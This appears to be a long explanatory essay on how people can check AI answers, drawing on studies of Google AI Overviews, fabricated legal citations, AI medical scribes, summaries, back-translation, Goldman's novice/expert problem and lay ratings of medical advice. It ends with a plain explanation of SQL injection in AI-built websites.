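The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of more than 4,000 factual questions with known answers that OpenAI built for testing AI models. Oumi's software ran each search, captured the overview and collected the passages it cited. Oumi then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to check whether the overview answered the question correctly, and its own model, HallOumi++, to check whether the cited passages supported each sentence. Staff reviewed some of these verdicts by hand. On 25 accurate overviews, they found no false positives and about 3% false negatives,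 which is reassuring, but the sample is small for a study of this size.

The 56% figure sounds worse than it is. An answer counted as accurate if it got the question right, but as grounded only if the sources supported every claim in it. An overview that gave the correct opening year but added an unsupported remark about the building would be accurate but ungrounded. Overall, the sources supported 67% of individual claims. If each claim independently had a 67% chance of being supported, an overview with three claims would be fully grounded only 30% of the time (0.67³ ≈ 0.30). Oumi also compared the overviews with the cited passages, not with whole web pages, so some "unsupported" claims may have been confirmed elsewhere on those pages.

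A user who rejected every answer that its sources did not fully support would reject 56% of the accurate answers. Out of 100 answers, 91 would be accurate, and the user would reject about 51 of them. Even if the user also rejected all nine wrong answers, only 9 of the 60 rejected answers, or 15%, would be wrong. When a link fails to support an answer, it is more sensible to look for another source than to conclude that the answer is false.

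Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't reflect what people search for. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA and on Google's corrected version differ by no more than about three percentage points. This addresses the objection about errors but not the one about the choice of questions. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that SimpleQA consists of questions that at least one AI model got wrong during screening, so we should expect more mistakes on it than on everyday searches. The Decoder also notes that the analysis did not test whether people would have done better with ordinary search results.

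These objections mostly concern the level of the figures. They apply less to the change between October and February, because both rounds used the same questions. Part of that change could still have a harmless explanation. For example, if Gemini 3 wrote longer overviews, each would have contained more claims and so more chances for an unsupported one.

Users could tell little about an overview's accuracy from the kinds of sources it cited. Facebook and Reddit were the second and fourth most cited sites among 5,380 sources, but accurate overviews cited Facebook 5% of the time and inaccurate ones 7%.

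### Answers that mention evidence without showing it

Assistants also refer to evidence without linking to it, with phrases such as "research shows" or "according to experts". Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, measured how common this is in 489,283 exchanges, each made up of an assistant's answer and the user's next message. Some came from conversations that people shared publicly, and others from ChatGPT users who agreed to have their chats recorded. In 368,644 of the exchanges, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that could in principle be checked.

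Within that group, 31.9% of answers appealed to research, reports, experts or some other authority, while only 1.33% contained a written-out web address. In a small manual check, only 67% of the phrases flagged by the detection software were real appeals to authority, which would lower the 31.9% to about 21%. The software may also have missed some appeals. Even at 21%, appeals to authority were about 16 times as common as web addresses.

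The gap was probably smaller on users' screens, because some links may have disappeared when the conversations were saved. Perplexity, an AI search engine built around showing its sources, had web addresses in only 0.5% of its answers in this collection. When its answers contained something that looked like a citation, the source was missing from the record 39.8% of the time. The data also end in 2025, so they don't show how often current assistants provide links.

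Biswas and Lin then used a language model to classify what users did next. In 28.7% of the exchanges with a checkable answer, the user either asked for support ("What is your source?") or disputed the answer ("The notice says Monday"). In the rest, the user carried on without visible doubt. But in a tenth of the conversations with at least five checkable answers, users asked for support or disputed the answer at least 70% of the time.

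The share of answers that people verify could be higher or lower than 28.7%. Transcripts don't record clicks or visits to other websites, so someone who looks up a deadline, finds that the assistant was right and moves on to the next question counts as having accepted the answer without checking. Someone who types "Are you sure?" counts as checking, although they have only asked the same system again.

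In the transcripts, people tended to scrutinize answers with links more often than answers without them. After adjusting for the topic, the platform and several other factors, the ratio of checking to accepting was 1.73 times as high when the answer included a web address, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 1.86 times as high. The links may have prompted people to look more closely, or people who were already doubtful may have asked for links.

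### Do links help people catch mistakes?

Experiments can separate these explanations, because researchers decide who sees a link. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) asked 4,927 people, chosen to represent the US adult population, how much they trusted search answers on subjects such as inflation, vaccines and gun control. Some saw AI-generated answers with references, and others saw the same answers without them. References increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them. Invented, broken or otherwise invalid references increased trust as much as valid ones.

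A broken link shouldn't make an answer more credible to someone who has tried it. Since invalid references raised trust as much as valid ones, most participants either didn't check them or didn't let what they found affect their ratings. They seem to have treated the presence of a reference as a sign of quality, which is a plausibility judgement. Their higher trust was not necessarily a mistake, because the answers were the same in every group and a bad link doesn't make a good answer worse.

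References also led people to click more and spend more time on the results. But participants who trusted the AI more clicked more while spending less time, so a click does not show that someone read the source carefully.

Good public figures on how often people click cited sources in everyday use are hard to find. Li and Aral point out that only the search companies can run experiments on their live products, and that these companies are unlikely to publish the results. The Decoder reports that Google denies taking traffic away from other websites but has released no numbers. Oumi mentions a study in which visits to media sites fell by more than half between early 2024 and early 2026. That drop is consistent with people clicking less, but most visits to news sites were never attempts to check anything. Yazan and colleagues tracked participants' browsing directly in their experiment, but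 during a quiz rather than in everyday use.

*Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on what happens when people do look at search results. In the study, 560 people each rated the accuracy of nine AI answers from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). Three of the answers were correct, three contained a minor error and three contained a major one. One group saw only the answers. Another also saw the top three Google results for each question, and a third had to run a Google search themselves and upload a screenshot of it. The table shows the average ratings.

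| Group | Correct answers | Minor errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Results supplied | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Search results made people more suspicious of wrong answers, whether they ran the search themselves or were given the results. Only people who ran their own searches also became more confident in correct answers. The average confidence gap between correct answers and those with minor errors was 0.32 points without search results, 0.62 with supplied results, and 0.74 with participants' own searches.

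Even then, people rated answers with minor errors about 3.4 out of 5, on the accurate side of the scale. About 91% of the search results included a correct answer, so people had the evidence in most cases. That may also explain why searching helped here, while in the false-news experiments described earlier it made people more likely to believe false stories. Searching can do harm when the top results are wrong or irrelevant.

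The experiment shows that searching works better than not searching, but not that people will choose to search, because the researchers required one group to do so. It also gives companies a reason to be reluctant to help users find mistakes, because both groups with search results gave the AI a lower overall rating than the group without them, about 3.3 out of 5 compared with 3.55.

The academics in the study by Visani Scozzi and colleagues could choose whether to check the AI's answers, and they were better trained in using sources than most people. Nine said they did not trust AI assistants. Yet six put off checking until they needed the information for a paper or other work, and the researchers worry that such delayed checks may never happen. Six noticed inaccuracies and accepted them without investigating, sometimes because the error made no difference to the task. One participant checked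 a quotation, found it essentially right, and left the next two unchecked.

It can be reasonable to put off a ten-minute check of a reference that may never be used. But by the time the academic needs the reference, they may remember the claim and forget that they never checked it.

### Court cases that never existed

Lawyers are trained to check their references and have a strong incentive to do so, but some still don't. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit against an airline, two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned them in 2023.

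The best-known count of similar incidents is Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions that deal with invented AI material, mostly citations. It contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks reports that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. In the UK, a separate list by the barrister Matthew Lee reached 100 confirmed or suspected cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

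A simple lookup would expose most of these inventions. The nonprofit Free Law Project runs a free tool called Citation Lookup, which takes a legal citation and opens the case it refers to. A version for software developers checks every citation in a brief against more than 18 million in its collection and flags those it can't find. A flagged citation may still be genuine, since the collection may lack that case, but the lawyer then knows which citations to check. At a minute each, checking 30 citations by hand would take half an hour, which is a small effort to avoid a court sanction.

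Even lawyers sometimes skip this check. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report about a senior crown prosecutor in England who relied on a nonexistent case, which apparently came from an AI answer to an internet search. Two High Court judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory". Masnick, in *ai hallucinations*, reports that lawyers for an anti-pornography group in the United States were caught citing fake cases and then filed a corrected brief that contained more of them.

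Other professions have had similar failures. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports that the New York Times found several invented or misattributed quotations in a book about AI and truth, and that a reporter who covered AI lost their job for publishing invented quotations. Both writers presumably knew that language models make things up, but knowing this is not enough to identify a false quotation, since an invented one looks like the others.

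Charlotin does not think the number of court cases is large, "all things considered". That seems fair given how many people now use AI for legal work. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports on a Stanford study that found signs of AI use in more than a third of this year's civil lawsuits in two California counties, excluding debt collection cases. But the database includes only fabrications that somebody noticed and a court then wrote about, so the real number must be higher.

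The problem also seems to be shrinking. Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by 23 November, a pace that would give about 200 for the full quarter. Recent figures may rise as more decisions are found, but Charlotin believes the decline is real and attributes it to better AI models and tools.

If so, a lookup can catch fewer of the remaining errors. Hicks describes research in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside, or conceded points the client didn't need to concede. An assistant may also cite a real case for something the court never said. Citation Lookup will open that case without any warning. Someone has to read the decision to catch the error, and a person without a lawyer may not understand it well enough to notice.

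## Summaries and translations

A person who asks for a summary usually has the source. A tenant with a 30-page lease could check every sentence of an AI summary against it, but checking thoroughly means reading the lease, which is the work the summary was meant to save. Someone who asks for a translation has both texts but can read only one of them, which makes it hard to check the translation against the original.

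### Added, distorted or left out

Suppose a lease lets the tenant leave after six months with two months' notice and lets the landlord raise the rent every March. A summary can add a term the lease never mentions, such as permission to keep a cat. It can misstate a term, for example by giving the notice period as one month. It can also leave out a term, such as the rent increase.

To find an addition or a distortion, the tenant takes each sentence in the summary and looks for the matching passage in the lease. They might notice the missing rent increase while doing this, but only by chance, because no sentence in the summary refers to it. To search for omissions deliberately, they have to go through the lease and decide whether the summary should have included each clause. That takes longer because the lease is longer, and it takes judgement because a good summary leaves most things out.

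Additions are easy to find by comparing the output with its source, but they aren't always false. In *What’s Going On With Me*, researchers had GPT-4 rewrite hospital discharge letters in plain language for patients. Of the 860 sentences it produced, 207 (24.1%) contained medical information that GPT-4 had added, but only 31 sentences in total were medically incorrect. A patient who compared the two letters could see that the original didn't support the added information, but would have to look elsewhere to check it.

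### The arithmetic of spot checks

Most people who check a summary at all will check only part of it. Suppose a summary has 50 sentences, two of them wrong, and the user compares ten random sentences with the source. The user misses both errors only if both are among the 40 unchecked sentences. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

1 − (40 × 39)/(50 × 49) ≈ 36%.

| Sentences checked | Chance of finding at least one of the two errors |
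|---|---|
| 10 | 36% |
| 15 | 51% |
| 25 | 76% |
| 34 | 90% |

These figures assume that the user recognises every wrong sentence they check. Deliberately choosing which sentences to check usually works better than choosing at random. In a lease, the sentences to check are those that contain sums of money, dates or the word "not".

Checking the sentences in a 50-sentence summary gives the user no chance of finding an omission, however many they check. Checking random sentences from the source instead helps only a little. If a lease has 600 sentences and the summary omits one important clause, a tenant who reads 60 random sentences from the lease has a 10% chance of seeing that clause, and must then notice that the summary lacks it.

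Before reading the summary, the tenant can write down questions such as "When can I leave?", "Can the rent go up?" and "Who repairs the boiler?" If the summary doesn't answer one of them, the tenant can search the lease for the answer. This is a more efficient way to find omissions, but it only works for those the tenant can anticipate.

### A census of medical notes

An AI scribe listens to a medical consultation and drafts a note for the patient's record, which the doctor then checks and signs. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, August 2026) counts the errors made by three commercial scribes. The researchers ran 142 consultations through all three products. Of the consultations, 57 were recordings of UK doctors with actors as patients, 45 came from a collection of US consultations, and the researchers wrote the other 40. One product wrote two notes per consultation, and two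 products' notes are missing for one consultation, so there were 565 notes in total.

AI models did most of the checking. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 searched each note 12 times, usually for one type of error at a time, and proposed 13,678 possible errors. It rated 5,898 of them important enough to go to a panel of two models, Claude Opus 5 again and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Each compared the note with the full transcript and was told to reject a suspected error if there was any defensible reason to. When the two disagreed, GPT-5.4 decided. The panel confirmed 618 errors, and 177 notes (31.3%) contained at least one.

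In one consultation, the doctor prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note gave half that dose. Two of the AI scribes recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. The scribes had no access to patient records, and some of their errors were invented names, sexes and dates. If these errors are excluded, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%.

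The panel confirmed some kinds of error much more often than others.

| Suspected error | Candidates | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose or measurement | 115 | 37 | 32.2% |
| Invented content | 395 | 97 | 24.6% |
| Omission | 1,284 | 78 | 6.1% |

The panel confirmed about twice as many omissions as dose errors, but far more omissions had been suspected. Anyone with the transcript can check whether a dose matches, while an omission counts as an error only if the note needed the missing fact. GPT-5.5 later reviewed 40 of the rejected omissions and attributed 65% of the rejections to the fact being unimportant or unnecessary in that kind of note, and another 25% to the fact appearing elsewhere in the note.

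The headline rate of one note in three depends heavily on the panel's deliberately demanding standard of proof. The researchers took 1,295 of the candidate errors, from 115 notes, and asked Claude Opus 5 to keep any that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record. It confirmed 79.0% of them, compared with 9.3% under the strict instruction. The share of notes with at least one error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%.

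Two clinicians also checked samples without knowing the panel's verdicts. One, an author of the study, upheld 20 of 21 confirmed errors, and the other, who had no part in it, upheld all 12 they saw. But they also accepted all 13 rejected errors mixed in with them. Their standards may have been closer to the lenient one, or they may have tended to agree with whatever they were shown. The census had no notes written by doctors for comparison, so it can't show whether scribes make more mistakes than doctors do.

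### Do readers notice what is missing?

The census did not measure how many of these errors a doctor would have caught before signing. A smaller study, *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, gives some idea. Its audit of 50 AI drafts found six omissions and one invention, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Six doctors worked from the draft containing the invention. Five removed it, and the least experienced left it in. The researchers also checked the omissions against notes the same doctors had written without AI. In 21 of 36 cases, the doctor had left out the same item, which suggests many of these omissions didn't matter much.

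*For the record*, a review of research on clinical voice tools, warns that omissions may be particularly hard to identify because the reader has to notice what is missing. But in an experiment with errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients, doctors caught between a quarter and a third of the errors, and did about as well on omissions as on false statements. Doctors know what such a message should contain, though, so the result may not carry over to ordinary users who lack that kind of knowledge, such as a tenant reading their first lease.

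AI models do catch additions and alterations much more often than omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper to the census that cites that experiment, tested whether AI models could find a single error planted in a medical note when they had the transcript. It measured how often a model scored the flawed note below an intact version, so guessing would give 50%. Across eight ways of setting up the check, models scored the flawed note lower 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an addition or alteration, and 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission.

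Changing the wording of the request helped little, but having the model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note helped more. One version of this method detected 24.6% of notes with omissions, with a false alarm rate of 2.7%. Another detected 36.9%, with a false alarm rate of 6.2%. Since both versions missed most of these notes, an assistant's "no" to the question "Is anything missing?" is weak evidence that a summary is complete. It is more useful to ask for a list of the main points in the source, each with a page number, and compare that list with the summary.

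### Summaries of research and news

A summary can distort a claim by leaving out a few words. Suppose a study found that a drug reduced pain in 60% of patients with mild arthritis, and an AI summarizes this as "the drug reduces arthritis pain". Nothing in the summary is invented, but the claim is now much broader. A reader who compares the summary with the study can see the difference but may take it for a fair simplification.

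Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured how often AI summaries generalise a study's conclusions. They tested ten models on 200 abstracts from science and medical journals, and some of the models on 100 full medical articles as well, for a total of 4,900 summaries. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it dropped quantities ("patients" for "60% of patients"), put a past result in the present tense, or turned a finding into a recommendation. The three worst models produced broader conclusions than the originals in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. For the full articles, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in AI summaries as in summaries written by experts.

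Asking for accuracy seemed to make summaries worse. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had generalised conclusions, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries after a plain request and 80 after a request to avoid inaccuracies. Summaries by the three Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts. All ten models tested are now out of date, and some of the changes were probably harmless, since changing "reduced" to "reduces" doesn't always mislead readers. The study still shows that asking for accuracy doesn't remove the need to check a summary.

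Users who ask an AI assistant about the news often have no single source to check the answer against. For the European Broadcasting Union (EBU)'s *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public media organisations in 18 countries tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Professional journalists judged the answers on accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion. The EBU and BBC found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers. The most common problem was sourcing, which affected 31% of answers overall. Gemini's rate was 72%, and the other three were all below 25%. DW, a German broadcaster that took part, reported major factual errors in 20% of answers.

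Newer tests suggest that chatbots have become good at some parts of this. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a test in which NPR and the rating company NewsGuard put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had shelled. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. The test provides little evidence about ordinary news questions, which don't usually contain a falsehood to reject.

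*Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) reports that chatbots can get facts right and still fail on context and judgement. A reader could confirm every sentence of an answer that omits context and still come away with the wrong impression.

### Translations the user cannot read

A complete translation should keep everything in the original, so any missing sentence is an error, and the user doesn't have to decide whether it was important. Even someone who can't read the translation can sometimes count its paragraphs or numbered points and check that the figures match, but they usually can't tell whether the rest is translated correctly.

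Xiao, Zhang and colleagues studied what people notice in translations without help in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025). At a language museum in Washington, 452 visitors tried to find an object lost by a fictional Spanish speaker. They read her Spanish messages with English translations and chose which of two pictures showed the place she meant. Two of the four translations contained errors. In one message, she wrote that she had stepped on letters and signs in many languages, meaning a decorated floor. The translation began "Write letters and signs", which suggested a wall of sticky notes.

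In a study by Xiao and colleagues, visitors with good Spanish noticed all types of translation error. Those with some Spanish noticed clumsy English but not errors of meaning. Those with none did not rate the faulty translations significantly lower, even when the English was as odd as "Look at a bristle instrument in a showcase". This group had only 63 people, so a small effect could have gone undetected. The researchers conclude that visitors who weren't bilingual often relied on bad translations because they had no way to judge them, rather than because they believed them.

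### Translating it back

The usual workaround is back-translation, in which the user translates the text back into their own language and compares the result with what they wrote. Either step can introduce an error, but the user sees only the combined result. *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) points out that the second step can also hide an error made in the first.

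Suppose an English-speaking patient in Lisbon wants to tell a doctor "I am constipated". The table gives two made-up examples of what could go wrong.

| Portuguese translation | What the doctor understands | Back-translation | What the patient concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Estou constipado* | I have a cold | I am constipated | The translation is right |
| *Tenho prisão de ventre* | I am constipated | I have a prison of the belly | The translation is wrong |

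In the first row, the system confuses two similar words, then makes the same mistake in reverse when translating back. In the second row, the Portuguese is correct but the return translation is too literal. Using a different system to translate back makes it less likely that two mistakes will cancel out, but it can't prevent an overly literal return translation.

In an experiment on translation from English into Czech and Estonian, seeing a back-translation made people more confident but did not improve the final translations (Zouhar, Novák and colleagues, 2021, *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*). Mehandru and colleagues obtained a more favourable result in a setting where errors were dangerous. They showed 65 doctors, none of whom knew Chinese, 28 sentences from real emergency department instructions with Chinese translations by Google Translate. The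 doctors decided whether to give each translation to a patient, first without help and then with either a back-translation or an automatic quality rating.

Among doctors given a back-translation, 94% correctly withheld a clinically high-risk translation of a sentence about two antibiotics, compared with 53% of those given a quality rating. The figures were 91% and 37% for a sentence about a drained knee. But across all sentences, only the quality rating significantly improved a score that combined accuracy with confidence. Doctors with a back-translation did better than those with the rating on bad translations but worse on good ones. In an emergency department, a higher false alarm rate may be acceptable if it helps catch a dangerous instruction, provided that an interpreter is available to review what the doctor rejects.

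Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) report in *Should I Share this Translation?* that back-translation also helps ordinary users. They asked 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish to imagine passing on COVID-19 advice to a Spanish-speaking neighbour. For each of 20 translations, half good enough to share, participants decided whether to send it or have a bilingual person review it, first without help and then with one of four aids.

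| Aid | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Possible errors highlighted in the Spanish | 64.7% |
| AI explanation of the translation's quality | 69.3% |
| Back-translation | 71.6% |
| Questions answered from both the original and the back-translation | 76.5% |

The question table might list the question of how long someone should isolate, with "14 days" from the original next to "4 days" from the back-translation. This shows the user a specific difference, but like any check that uses a back-translation, it can hide real errors or show false ones. Participants found the AI explanation as helpful as the question table, but it led them to change a right decision to a wrong one more often (13.3% of cases, compared with 7.8%). With every aid except the AI explanation, they were significantly better at recognising good translations than bad ones.

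## Expert advice and predictions

Anyone who speaks both languages can check a Portuguese translation, but far fewer people can tell whether a rash can wait until Monday, whether a court would enforce a clause in an employment contract, or whether to pay off a loan before saving for a pension. The medical guideline, the statute and the interest rate may all be public, but applying them to one person's case takes training. Sometimes the evidence arrives too late to be useful, or the outcome never shows whether the advice was good. Much of this advice, whether it comes from a person or an AI, is a credence good, meaning that users can't judge its quality even after they have acted on it.

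*What's the Difference?* (2026), a paper on AI self-diagnosis, points out that laypeople aren't trained to interpret symptoms, compare possible diagnoses, or judge how reliable an AI answer is in their own case. They therefore have few independent grounds for checking a recommendation and are easier to sway. Patients have much the same problem with human doctors, and Plato already asked how anyone could tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one.

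### Judging an expert without being one

*Experts*, by the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), asks how a layperson can reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. Goldman distinguishes esoteric statements, which belong to the expert's field and a novice cannot assess from their own knowledge, from exoteric statements, which a novice may be able to assess. "Your potassium is too high for this drug" is esoteric for most patients, while "You said you take this drug every morning" is exoteric.

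Some esoteric statements are full of technical terms, while others, such as "this mole looks harmless", use plain words but still can't be checked by an ordinary user. Assistants are good at putting technical statements into plain words, because they will explain any term on request. The user then understands the claim but may be no better able to tell whether it is true.

Novices usually can't assess an expert's claim directly, so Goldman lists five sources of evidence about the expert: the expert's arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), the expert's interests and biases, and the expert's track record.

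A novice who can't check an expert's premises can still watch how the expert argues. If one expert rebuts every point and the rival never manages to, Goldman takes this as some evidence that the first knows more. He is more wary of quick, smooth replies, because a skilled debater can produce them without knowing the subject. A language model's fluent replies are almost no evidence that it is right, since it can reply fluently to any objection even when it is wrong. Users can still check the exoteric part of its argument, meaning the claims that take no expertise to verify. For example, if advice about a rash assumes that the patient has no fever and takes no other medicine, the patient can check both assumptions. If either is false, the advice may not apply.

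Agreement from other experts adds evidence only if they are at least partly independent. In Goldman's example, a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, so a thousand of them add nothing to the guru's own opinion. He shows this with probabilities. If expert X asserts a claim H, the odds that H is true should change by the factor

P(X asserts H, if H is true) / P(X asserts H, if H is false).

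If expert Y then agrees, the odds change by a further factor:

P(Y agrees with X, if H is true) / P(Y agrees with X, if H is false).

For a blind follower, both probabilities are 1, so the second factor is 1 and the odds don't change. Y's agreement is also worthless as evidence if Y agrees with X only 40% of the time, as long as that rate is the same whether or not H is true.

Suppose a yes-or-no question starts at even odds and two advisers are each right 80% of the time. The first adviser's answer then has an 80% chance of being right. If the second adviser judges independently and agrees, that chance rises to 16/17, or about 94%. If the second adviser instead agrees with 90% of the first's right answers and 60% of the first's wrong ones, agreement raises the chance to only about 86%.

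In *When experts disagree*, David Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general, because its proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. Whether or not the principle holds for human experts, two chats with the same model share the same training, so their answers are far from independent. A doctor who examines the patient before seeing the assistant's answer gives a much more independent second opinion than one who reads the answer first.

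Credentials are harder to apply to an AI assistant. Goldman treats a degree or licence as a sign that established experts were satisfied with someone's grasp of the field's methods and basic facts. A medical licence also implies years of supervised work with patients. According to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), Dominic King of Microsoft AI thinks that models have become very good at multiple-choice medical tests but that these tests don't resemble real practice. A company can also replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name, so an old exam result may come from a different model.

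A novice can often learn about an adviser's interests more easily than about their competence. Goldman cites a study which found that 38% of nonprofit-funded reports on new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. An AI assistant has an advantage over some human advisers because it earns no fee from an operation it recommends, but its maker has an interest in making it look good. For example, the company that built the diagnostic system discussed below announced its results under the title *Building Medical Superintelligence*.

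### What makes an eclipse forecast checkable

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence, but it is not obvious how someone who knows nothing about a field can count how often an expert in it has been right.

He answers that a statement can be esoteric at one time and exoteric at another. His example is a forecast that people in Santa Fe, New Mexico, will see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people today could only guess whether this is true, but on that day anyone in Santa Fe will be able to tell by looking at the sky through a suitable filter. If somebody repeatedly makes such forecasts and turns out to be right, a novice can conclude, without learning any astronomy, that they have a method that works.

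This works partly because lucky guesses are unlikely. Even partial eclipses are visible from a given town only about once every two or three years, so a date picked at random has roughly one chance in a thousand of being right. Three correct dates in a row would be almost impossible to explain by luck. Goldman makes the same point about a doctor who must choose one medicine out of tens of thousands. He adds that once novices have confirmed that a few people are experts this way, they have some reason to trust those whom the experts train or vouch for.

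An assistant can have a track record too, but it may have little bearing on the question at hand. Someone who has tested forty of its spreadsheet formulas knows something about how reliable its formulas are, but very little about its advice on rashes. The track record must also come from questions whose correct answers the assistant had no access to. If a model has read a published medical case, including the diagnosis, naming that diagnosis doesn't show that it can diagnose. When Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) tested AI on published cases in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, they held back the 56 most recent cases as a separate test, partly because many had appeared after the models' training data ended.

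*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* agrees that novices have little hope of settling an expert dispute by assessing the issue themselves, but doubts that judging the experts instead will reliably give them a better justified opinion. Goldman concedes part of this. A juror, for instance, cannot look up how often two expert witnesses have been right before. Most people asking an AI assistant about a rash are in the same position, unless someone has tested the assistant on similar questions and published the results.

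### How laypeople rate medical answers

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested how people judge medical answers when they have little to go on besides the text. The researchers took 150 patients' questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, an online health platform, and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four doctors rated 56% of the AI answers high in accuracy and 44% low. The researchers then selected 30 high-accuracy AI answers, 30 low-accuracy ones and 30 of the doctors' replies. GPT-3 is several generations old, so the 44% figure can't be applied to current assistants, but readers' reactions to poor answers may have changed much less.

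In one experiment, 98 people tried to tell whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, no better than guessing. In another, 96 people rated ten answers each without knowing the source.

| | Doctors' answers | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers who called the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
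| Completeness (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

Readers thought the low-accuracy AI answers were about as good as the doctors' replies. If calling an answer invalid counts as rejecting it, they rejected 13% of the low-accuracy AI answers (the detection rate) and 5% of the high-accuracy ones (the false alarm rate).

In one question from the study, a patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung and the treatment is a drainage tube. GPT-3's answer was that the surgery might help but that this was "not guaranteed". A reader without medical training who saw only GPT-3's answer would probably find it sensibly cautious.

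Readers also found the AI answers easier to understand. The doctors had typed some of their replies hastily, with misspellings and stray punctuation, which may have counted against them. In a third experiment, labels attributing the answers to a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI made little difference, except that the "doctor" label made high-accuracy AI answers seem more trustworthy.

The study probably overstates how dangerous the low-accuracy answers were. An answer counted as low accuracy even if three of the four doctors said it "may be" accurate and the fourth said it was. The doctors also knew that they were judging AI. When three of them later rated the human replies too, they scored the AI answers significantly lower for accuracy, but six other doctors who didn't know the source found no significant difference. The participants were not the patients who had asked the questions,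 and they saw only one answer to each question and could not ask a follow-up.

In *Exploring User Behavior and Validation Proficiency in Assessing Responses* (Huang and Hong, 2025), fifteen participants aged 22 to 27, recruited on a US university campus, judged ChatGPT's true-or-false answers to 30 questions about Alzheimer's disease. The answers came from GPT-3.5-turbo, another old model, and the researchers made sure that exactly two were wrong. Participants first judged each answer on its own, and later judged the same answers again with ten clickable Google results to check them against.

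| Average per participant | Answer only | With search results |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers not accepted (out of 28) | 8.40 | 6.33 |
| Wrong answers accepted (out of 2) | 1.00 | 1.47 |
| Time per question | 38.7 seconds | 82.0 seconds |

The search results helped participants accept about two more correct answers, but participants also accepted wrong answers more often. The increase in accepted errors fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052), and because there were only two wrong answers, it depends heavily on which two the researchers chose. Both concerned subtle points, one about recovery and the other about tremor. Some of the change may come from seeing the same answers twice. Still, participants spent an extra 22 minutes in total and seem to have become more trusting of the answers but no better at telling correct ones from wrong ones.

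In the experiment described earlier, where people checked AI answers with Google, search results made them more suspicious of errors. The difference may lie in how much interpretation the evidence needed. A search result that gives a different date directly contradicts an answer, while a page about the symptoms of dementia may mention tremor without making clear whether a particular statement is true. Huang and Hong also found that when people gathered information in more depth, a higher share of the answers they accepted were correct, while people who looked only superficially tended to accept more errors.

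### Code that works but is not safe

Users can test some aspects of code themselves but need an expert to check others. Suppose a yoga teacher who can't program has an AI assistant build a booking website. The teacher can book a class, cancel it and see whether the confirmation email arrives. But the site may also let a stranger read the whole customer list, and the teacher would see no sign of this on the screen.

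One way this can happen is that the site looks up customers by pasting whatever a visitor types into a database command. If the visitor types Ana, the command asks for every customer where

name = 'Ana'

The quotation marks tell the database where the name starts and ends. If a visitor types **' OR '1'='1** instead, the condition becomes

name = '' OR '1'='1'

The first quotation mark the visitor typed ends the name early, so the command now selects every customer whose name is blank or for whom 1 equals 1, which is all of them. Programmers call this SQL injection. The usual fix is to send the visitor's text to the database separately from the command, so the database never runs it as an instruction.

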